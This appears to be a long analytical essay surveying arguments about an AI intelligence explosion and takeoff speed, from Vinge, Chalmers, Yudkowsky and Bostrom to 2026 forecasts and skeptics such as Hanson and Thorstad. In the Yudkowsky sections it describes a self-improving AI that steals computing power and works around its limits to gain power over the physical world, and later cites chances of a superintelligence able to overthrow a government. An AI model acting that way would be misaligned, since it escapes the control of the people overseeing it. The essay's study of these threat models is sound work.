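Vinge's argument requires takeoff to be "vertical" only in the sense that it happens too fast for people to respond. He wrote of an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and an exponential curve has no vertical asymptote. His argument requires only the aftermath to be unpredictable, though he ventured some guesses about it, such as minds that copy and merge parts of themselves. He was ambivalent about whether the onset could be foreseen. He gave a range of dates and listed symptoms to watch for, including the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, but he expected the trigger itself to surprise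 people, perhaps even the researchers who were "just tweaking some parameters".

Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people believe, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and there would be no runaway. The essay does not estimate how much a more intelligent mind would speed up the design of the next one.

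### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument as a set of premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He used "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Provided that no "defeater", such as a disaster or a ban, gets in the way, the argument runs:

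1. Before long, people will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

The three premises are together sufficient for the conclusion, but Chalmers did not think all of them were necessary. Enhanced human brains might lead to superintelligence without AI coming first, and a system well below human level might also do so in principle if it could improve itself.

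He gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The second premise holds if people first build AI with what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that is easy to improve to yield more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Brain emulation may not, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Emulated researchers might still help to find an extendible method.

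Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. The thesis says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that system can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 49 such generations intelligence has risen a hundredfold. If each gain is instead half the size of the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence levels off about 21% above the human level, however many generations follow.

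Chalmers accepted that this was perhaps the most promising place to challenge his argument. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He pointed out that Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. I expect this reply to persuade few critics.

 The comparison is between two people facing the same problem, whereas the thesis is about successive generations of designers, whose problems may get harder.

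Two qualifications make the thesis easier to defend. It only needs to hold for one class of systems, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. It can also be about a capacity other than intelligence, such as programming ability, provided that the capacity helps to create more of itself and correlates with other abilities people care about. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) still considers the growth assumptions scientifically implausible.

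Defeaters are whatever stops people or machines from using a capacity they have. Some are situational, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or prevent others from building it, and AI+ systems might not want successors. The definition is deliberately narrow, because the conclusion would be trivial if "defeater" meant "anything that prevents a singularity". Diminishing returns, for instance, are a reason to think the third premise false, not a defeater. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle.

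Chalmers's argument makes weaker claims about timing than its reputation suggests. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades, although he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. The proportionality thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes, so to get "soon after" in the third premise, he added the assumption that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain.

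He treated growth in speed, of the kind Solomonoff modelled, as a separate "speed explosion" that could happen with or without an intelligence explosion. He accepted that physical limits would keep both finite. His argument therefore doesn't require an asymptote or a jump, and it would still be sound if superintelligence came decades after human-level AI. It also doesn't require takeoff to be unpredictable in any sense.

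### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is how much each improvement contributes to the next. In what Yudkowsky called cognitive reinvestment, mental work produces larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then do more mental work. Farming, science and computers all brought large gains, but people could not use those gains to get bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could enlarge or speed up its own mind.

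Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. Each time the team drew a control rod further out, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. On the afternoon of 2 December, Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

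At that point k was only 1.0006. The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products, and k was above 1 only with these delayed neutrons included. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example therefore already allows for the objection in *Why AI may not foom* that a multiplication factor is a poor guide to speed.

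In Yudkowsky's hard takeoff, k is well above 1 and the generations are short. The AI improves its own code, or rents or steals more computing power, so it does not have to wait for new chip factories.

The pile also illustrates Yudkowsky's view of prediction. Fermi had calculated that it would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, because he understood neutrons and uranium. Someone who knew only that the neutron count had always levelled off before would have expected it to do so again. Yudkowsky thought our understanding of cognitive algorithms was closer to that person's than to Fermi's. The threshold could be predicted in principle, but nobody has the theory needed to locate it.

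He made a similar case against extrapolating Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so the trend should change if the engineers do. In about 21 hours, minds running a million times faster than ours would experience as much time as passed between Socrates's birth and Turing's death. It would be odd if they still took 18 months to develop each generation of chips, although they might have to wait for the factories.

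### Whether each step gets harder

The most direct objection to the comparison with a pile is that each discovery may well make the next one harder, whereas splitting one uranium atom does not make the next harder to split. If the easy discoveries come first, k could start above 1 and fall below it before AI had improved much.

Yudkowsky described an extreme version called the "intelligence fizzle". In it, the number of possible designs is so vast that w units of work yield an improvement of only log w. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement. Adding these to the original 1,000 raises the next yield to only 6.915, and further rounds barely increase it.

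He first answered that he was using the pile as a simple process to introduce a more complicated one, not arguing by analogy. AI also differs from the pile in a way that makes an explosion more likely, because a rational agent looks for ways around whatever limits it, while uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out.

The more substantial answer comes from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence required exponentially more effort than the last, later gains should have taken evolution far longer than earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

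Brain size gives a second clue. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Evolution tends to favor using energy where it most improves survival and reproduction. Because our ancestors' brains grew, Yudkowsky inferred that better mental algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable. If those algorithms had left little to gain from further thought, our ancestors should have evolved smaller brains with the same abilities and used the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system.

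Natural selection achieved all this without becoming more intelligent, whereas in a self-improving AI, each improved mind makes the next improvement. Yudkowsky argued that if constant pressure produced steady gains, pressure that grows with each gain should produce accelerating ones. He saw no reason why the problem should become sharply harder just above the human level.

This evidence counts against the logarithmic model, at least over the range that evolution covered. It is much weaker evidence about k in AI research, because it comes from one lineage, stops at the human level, and measures reproductive success rather than skill at designing minds. Yudkowsky himself called the short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also attributed to Hanson the view that no single AI would matter much beside the whole world economy.

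### How little might start an explosion

Good's explosion begins with a machine that far surpasses every human being. Yudkowsky regarded such a machine as sufficient but much more than necessary. He thought an AI that was very good at computer science could start an explosion even if it was poor at, say, charming people.

His upper bound was an imagined AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running faster than a human brain and exploring many ideas in parallel. If that system could not build something better than itself, neither could people. The lower bound was a program such as an optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster but gains little from being run on itself. His median estimate was between the two, significantly below the fast von Neumann.

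An AI in this range might make up for being less intelligent than a human computer scientist by trying many more improvements. It would also have an advantage over natural selection, which did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations. But Yudkowsky allowed for a less explosive possibility, in which an AI contributes little until it can do computer science about as well as people, just as mice would have a hard time improving mice.

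Starting an explosion is only part of a hard takeoff. His scenario also assumes that the AI can get large gains from hardware it already has or can quickly obtain, keep reinvesting them until it is far ahead of people, and turn this lead into power over the physical world. He suggested it might gain that power by predicting protein structures and designing molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely solved protein structure prediction without being a general intelligence or starting a takeoff, so that milestone turned out to be a poor marker of takeoff.

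Yudkowsky thought the onset was so hard to foresee because an explosion had a wide range of possible starting points. AI developers keep building systems that combine more intelligence with more search than earlier ones. None had set off an explosion by 2013, so he thought any single new system had much less than an even chance of doing so. He thought it far more likely that one of them eventually would, but could not say which.

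Yudkowsky was also very unsure of the path. The period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last years, months, days or seconds. Any of the shorter times would be too fast for humans to respond, and none of them requires an asymptote or a jump. He differs most from Vinge about the aftermath, which he thought would depend mainly on the AI's preferences. Its designers could in principle choose those preferences, so the outcome might be foreseeable even if the steps, like Deep Blue's moves, were not.

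### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the same considerations into one formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of progress takes.

Suppose an AI is at level 10, people supply 10 units of effort a year, and each point of improvement takes 5 units, so the AI gains 2 points a year. If the AI then starts contributing effort equal to its own level, total effort doubles to 20 units and the pace doubles to 4 points a year. The pace after that depends on recalcitrance, which is how much effort each further point takes.

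| Recalcitrance as the AI improves | Points gained per year at level 100 | Years from level 10 to level 100 | Asymptote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to level | 2.2 | 36 | No |
| Stays at 5 | 22 | 8.5 | No |
| Falls in inverse proportion to level | 220 | 3 | Yes, after 3.5 years |

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low just when AI reached the human level. If a system lacked only one insight, finding it could take the system from well below human ability to well above it in one step. The arguments of Vinge, Chalmers and Yudkowsky do not require such a jump. Bostrom's "fast takeoff" takes minutes, hours or days, which is too fast for people to respond, whether or not it begins with a jump. It also requires the path to be quite unpredictable, since people who saw the insight coming could prepare for it.

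The formula helps organise the argument but does not supply a forecast. Nobody can measure recalcitrance separately from progress and effort, and the table shows how much depends on how recalcitrance will change.

### The warning of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent recent statement of this view. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

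Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less". They say better software alone could cause one, perhaps soon. They estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model uses for a day's worth of research. The result is 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way.

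Their most specific claim about speed is that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They calculate this with the research equation from the mathematics of growth, using an exponent of 1.39 that they derive from estimates for three areas of AI research. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, and in the model each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The tenfold increase therefore takes about nine doublings, or 17 months.

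The same equation, if extended, reaches infinity about 19 months after full automation. Chan and colleagues reject that result as impossible because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Their tenfold figure also depends on the exponent staying constant and on no other bottleneck appearing. The possible bottlenecks they list are diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs, which can take three months or more. They say that direct evidence on the last of these is lacking.

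The paper gives no figure for warning time, but it says that AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and that the possibility of full automation in that time should be taken seriously. Productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. In the paper's model, the pace of progress doubles about nine and a half months after full automation, then rises another fivefold in less than eight months. Anyone who waited for an unmistakable acceleration would therefore have used up more than half of those months.

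Chan and colleagues do not claim that an intelligence explosion is certain. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first says that, according to their paper, self-improving models "will" create one, but later reports that they think it far from certain. Chan and colleagues also do not predict a sudden jump or say that superhuman AI would be beyond human understanding. They allow that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

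So their argument requires takeoff to be "vertical" only in the sense that it outpaces the response to it, and doesn't require the onset to be unforeseeable. They want governments to require reports on how much research AI is doing and how fast it is improving, partly to detect the start of an explosion. They warn that the evidence could exist inside the companies without anyone outside seeing it. At Anthropic, for example, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

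Those figures fit poorly with Yudkowsky's prediction that a self-improving AI would either stall or improve explosively, with only a narrow range in between. However, he was describing AI without outside help, and Anthropic's systems still work alongside human researchers. The figures show a gradual handover from people to AI, but they don't show how abruptly progress would accelerate once the handover was complete.

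## The view that takeoff will be steep but continuous and open to forecasting

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion think there will be warning before it happens. They expect AI to take over AI research gradually, so that progress speeds up along curves people already measure. On this view, AI could quickly go far beyond human ability without takeoff beginning with a jump.

### Kurzweil's smooth curves

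The best-known version of this view is Ray Kurzweil's. In a 2001 essay on what he called the law of accelerating returns, he argued that any single technology follows an S-curve, in which it improves slowly at first, then fast, and then levels off. But as one technology nears its limits, people have more reason to develop the next, and the successive S-curves join into one smooth climb.

Kurzweil's main evidence was the growth in computing power per dollar. Over the twentieth century, computing passed through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He estimated that the doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2000. That is faster than exponential growth, but he thought it regular enough to extrapolate. He forecast human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045, sixteen years later. Vinge expected takeoff to be much faster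 than that.

Kurzweil preferred double-exponential to infinite growth partly because the world is finite and partly because he thought the double exponential fitted the historical data better. He also had a mechanism in mind. If knowledge grows through a network in which every member benefits from every other, the network's value rises with the square of its size, and the model has an asymptote. Kurzweil thought this overstated the benefit, because each member uses only part of the network, and he preferred a value proportional to n log n. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 members then multiplies the value by 2.2, rather than by four.

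Kurzweil's curve measures computing power, so using it to predict when human-level AI will arrive also requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. If that estimate were ten orders of magnitude too low, as Vinge thought possible, human-level AI would arrive 33 years later than predicted, assuming one doubling a year. The curve also gives little reason to expect progress to stay smooth once machines do the research.

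### A slightly worse version first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave such a reason in 2018. For most inventions, a slightly worse version is easier to build. It may be slower, more expensive or less reliable, but if it is nearly as useful and many developers are competing, somebody will build it first. So AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it. The mediocre version will already have sped up research and changed the economy by the time the excellent one arrives. Christiano allowed for exceptions such as nuclear weapons, which he attributed to unusual physics.

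Human evolution looks like a counterexample to continuous takeoff. Chimpanzees have brains only a few times smaller than ours and almost no technology, which suggests that a modest improvement can make an enormous difference. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology. Once it began to favour the relevant skills in our ancestors, those previously neglected skills improved fast. AI developers, by contrast, are already working hard on whatever makes AI useful, so they should have neglected fewer useful skills. This answer is weaker for any skill that developers have neglected, and they might neglect one until they see its value.

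Christiano proposed a test to separate the two views. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the periods could overlap, a sudden takeoff would also pass the test. For example, if the world economy grew at 3% a year and then doubled in twelve months, output would also have doubled over the four years ending with the boom.

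"Slow" is a misleading word for this kind of takeoff. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, against roughly 10% in China's fastest decades and about 3% for the world as a whole. Suppose successive doublings take four years, two years and one. World output would then rise eightfold in seven years, which would take 70 years at 3%. A government that waited for the four-year doubling to end before acting would have only two years before the one-year doubling began.

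Slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can be vertical in the strict sense. If the doublings in that example keep halving in length, output reaches infinity a year after the one-year doubling ends. If output replaces capability in the power-law equation, growth passes the test for any exponent up to 3. The test excludes a world that looks ordinary until just before AI transforms it. Christiano thought this was the real disagreement. He expected weaker AI to have made the world strange already, so "slow" takeoff means large effects sooner.

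### The exchange of 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in writing in late 2021. Christiano argued that when AI takes over from human researchers, its contribution to progress will have just caught up with theirs, so the total pace should be about twice what people alone would manage. If AI could improve itself far faster than people were improving it, it would have overtaken them earlier, when it was less capable. He guessed that people alone would double the efficiency of AI software roughly every year. With AI doing most of the work, he expected it to double every six months, with roughly hyperbolic growth from there.

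Yudkowsky thought there was a level of ability beyond which progress takes off, as it did when hominids became human, and that studying systems just below that level would reveal little about systems just above it. He could be compared to someone watching a steam locomotive with a missing valve. It moves only as fast as people can push it until someone fits the valve, and then it can reach full speed, with no intermediate stage at which its top speed was a fifth of that. The history of steam engines fits Christiano's view better. The first engines were inefficient pumps, and it took about a century of improvements before one could haul itself along a track. But gradual improvement in engine design doesn't guarantee that the first engine past some threshold will have a small effect.

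Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano was willing to bet on almost any measurable trend, since he expected nearly all of them to continue without a break. Yudkowsky's view mostly concerns what happens past the threshold and implies little about the years before, though he doubted that the economic boom in Christiano's test would come first, in part because regulation could keep AI out of much of the economy.

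Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though not by much. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should have moved to about two to one in his favour after this result, and fast progress in mathematics is different from a threshold in self-improvement.

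The two both expected AI to transform the world very quickly eventually, and Christiano accepted that in some models AI goes quickly from being much slower than people to being much faster. He found this most plausible where some friction had kept developers from using what was already possible. They disagreed about whether an almost complete self-improving AI would be almost as useful as a complete one.

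### Three loops with different delays

Even if self-improvement is powerful, its parts may start at different times. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or (with robots) build more chips. It measures all three by effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

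| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, with earlier loops running | Further room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months to adapt factories and print a new stock of chips | 75% | 10⁶-fold |
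| Chip production | Building, supplying and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 90% | 10⁵-fold |

The percentages are rough judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The last column shows the estimated distance to physical limits. Effective compute had recently been growing about tenfold a year, so the software loop alone has room for about twelve years of progress at that pace.

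Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in the order the table lists them. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI developers can collect the data needed to automate it by watching their own staff. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on in person. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI.

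The result could be an explosion in stages. In their "gradual" scenario, software and chip design are not enough to accelerate progress. It starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up only as robots build factories, until effective compute doubles within months. In the "bumpy" scenario, a rapid software explosion raises effective compute a thousandfold and then fades, and slower explosions follow. Construction would be visible for years, giving people time to prepare for the later stages.

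Their "rapid" scenario offers much less of this. Software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the other loops before the software loop has visibly slowed. So the argument from stages is strong only if the software loop stalls early, and they give about even odds that it accelerates. They consider Bostrom's fast takeoff very unlikely because training takes time and computing power is limited.

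### From trends to a range of takeoff speeds

Forecasters have tried to estimate dates from these considerations. The most detailed attempt is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, AI automates coding and then research taste (the skill of choosing which experiments to run), after which an intelligence explosion begins. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

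*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the project's August update, uses a three-parameter model to turn a trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, into a date. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in about May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after a correction, the date is November 2027. If it is seven months, the date is early 2029.

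The full model repeats this kind of calculation many times. Each run draws a value for every uncertain parameter, such as the growth of computing power or the rate at which AI's research taste improves, and simulates the years that follow. AI's growing contribution feeds back into the pace of progress, so the simulated trends depart from past ones. The length of takeoff in each run is the time between two milestones. Together, the runs give a distribution of dates for each milestone and a distribution of takeoff speeds, some of them very fast.

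The spread also depends on what the modellers include. Very fast takeoffs became less likely when they added the time it takes to train a model before new algorithms take effect. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead made further changes by hand. He capped the length of takeoff in many runs because the model leaves out the automation of chip research. He also set a six-month minimum with 25% probability, in case there are unknown steps that cannot be rushed.

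A simpler model can show which conclusions depend on such details. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. Its median date for more than 99% automation of AI research was late 2032. In most runs, AI efficiency still rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million by 2035, although the model did not assume full automation of coding or superhuman research taste. The two models differed much more on the date than on whether existing trends lead to extremely powerful AI.

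### How the forecasts have fared

The most closely watched forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is a scenario that describes month by month how AI might progress, with a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario contained many numbers, so people could check it.

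*Checking in on AI-2027* found that every prediction the AI 2027 scenario made for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, about a month late. In February 2026, a fuller assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), put quantitative progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, with more data, the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. The AI 2027 team thought the scenario's section on coding automation in early 2026 had held up well. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but as far as the team knew, this had not happened.

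Meanwhile, the team's forecasts moved later and then earlier. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecasts were slightly earlier still.

A much larger revision followed after METR estimated in early November that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. All of them now thought AI good enough to replace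 a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

The scenario's record depends on the measures used. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The scenario team itself estimated at the time that the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted. A member of the team replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looked at the length of research tasks that AI completes at an 80% success rate, and found that the scenario's figures were more than 100 times too long compared with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The gap with OpenAI's data was widening. That is a serious miss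 on one of the scenario's central measures, even if many short tasks can add up to a large speed-up.

Forecasters who extended past trends mostly underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model released weeks later scored about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd's own extrapolations had all predicted slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly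 been too optimistic, and only slightly.

### When the mechanism changes

The main objection, which Yudkowsky illustrated with Fermi's pile, is that a trend can hold until the mechanism behind it changes. *AI 2027*'s grades mostly cover a period when people still did most AI research. A good grade for that period is evidence about how fast people improve AI, but little evidence about what happens after they hand the work over to AI.

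Defenders of forecasting can reply that their models account for the change of mechanism by including AI's rising share of the research in their equations, rather than just extrapolating past trends. If the handover from people to AI is gradual, progress should start to speed up while people are still involved, so forecasters could measure the acceleration before the explosion is complete.

The events of 2026 support this reply's claim that takeoff is continuous, but not its claim that takeoff can be forecast. The speed-up did appear during the handover. Lifland and colleagues considered a path on which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, which is steep but not a jump. Yet three months in advance, their model had nearly ruled out a speed-up of that size. Continuity made it possible to notice the acceleration, which is much easier than forecasting it.

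They repaired the model by keeping only the simulated runs that matched the new estimates. In the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for an AI able to replace human researchers was February 2027. Also matching the May figure moved the median later, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But if under 4% of the original runs came close to what happened, the forecast now rests on parameter combinations they had thought unlikely. They also could not say with confidence why the model had gone wrong.

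Other forecasters have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50%, and points out that when a process is accelerating, small changes in the acceleration shift the dates greatly. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which does not show that automated researchers could quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli argues that these researchers might still need data that only other fields can supply. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise treats the report as strong evidence that full automation is near but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo puts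 the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%.

Christiano's forecast has become much more urgent. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless something slows progress. If that happened and world output doubled in a single year soon afterwards, a four-year doubling would not have had time to finish first. Takeoff would therefore be fast by Christiano's 2018 test, even if AI capability had risen continuously. Laboratory measurements might give some warning, but economic statistics would give almost none.

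## The view that acceleration fades before it becomes an explosion

Many people accept that AI is speeding up AI research but don't expect an explosion, because they doubt that the speed-up can sustain itself. It can do so only if each improvement supplies more research effort than the next one requires and nothing else that research needs runs short. If either condition fails early, progress gets faster for a while and then settles at a new steady pace or slows down again.

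### Many small improvements

Robin Hanson argued along these lines in a 2008 written debate with Yudkowsky. In his view, progress in most fields comes from many small improvements by different people, and insights that transform a whole field are rare. He thought a capable AI would need a large stock of knowledge and specialised skills as well as a good general design, so any single project would have to buy, copy or wait for most of what its AI needed.

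If a project makes 1% of the improvements it uses and gets the rest from elsewhere, becoming twice as good at making improvements raises the total flow by only 1%. Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart planned to use each new tool to build better ones, which is recursive self-improvement with people in the loop. The tools were remarkable, but the laboratory never moved far ahead of the rest of the computer industry.

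This argument is mainly about who gets ahead, and much less about how fast the whole world can advance. Hanson himself wrote in 2008 that the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, might double every week to every month if machine intelligence sped up growth as much as farming and industry did. His premise that improvements are widely dispersed also looks weaker for AI now. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, also rejects a fast takeoff, but describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating their hold on the best models and the resources to build the next ones. If a company makes half of the improvements it uses, doubling its own output gives it 50% more improvements in total.

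### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad disputes the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. For the sake of argument, he grants that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, so the arrival of human-level AI would not refute his objection.

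Thorstad emphasizes that the acceleration must be sustained. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to historical world population figures, which implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth had been accelerating, but it slowed in the following decades, and the population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Thorstad warns that AI progress could flatten out in the same way.

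Because growth like this is so unusual, Thorstad thinks the hypothesis starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence, which means more than showing that such growth is physically possible or that nobody has ruled it out. He adds that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that resources and physical laws set limits, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power that supports it.

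He then argues that the best-known defences don't meet this burden. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. Bostrom had suggested that an AI might improve quickly by absorbing the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that this would help, but points out that humanity already has the library and it has taken us only so far. (No one person has read more than a sliver of it, however, so an AI that had read it all might make connections that people have missed.)

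Thorstad's point about computing power is less convincing. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

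Thorstad invites opponents to propose a better measure. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which Cotra used for her forecasts, is a candidate because it has grown exponentially since 2019. But he also asks why growth in any such measure should bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI, and the growth in task length doesn't show that it would.

His argument is strongest against the hypothesis as he states it. Two years of AI progress at ten times the previous pace would fall well short of that hypothesis, and would need much less evidence to be believable.

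### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The best-known example is the semiconductor research behind Moore's law, whose productivity fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Chips kept improving on schedule only because the industry put far more people and money into the work.

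The eighteenfold fall in research productivity is a less serious problem for self-improving AI than it sounds, because chip capacity doubled about 21 times over that period, at one doubling every two years. If the extra difficulty was spread evenly, each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before.

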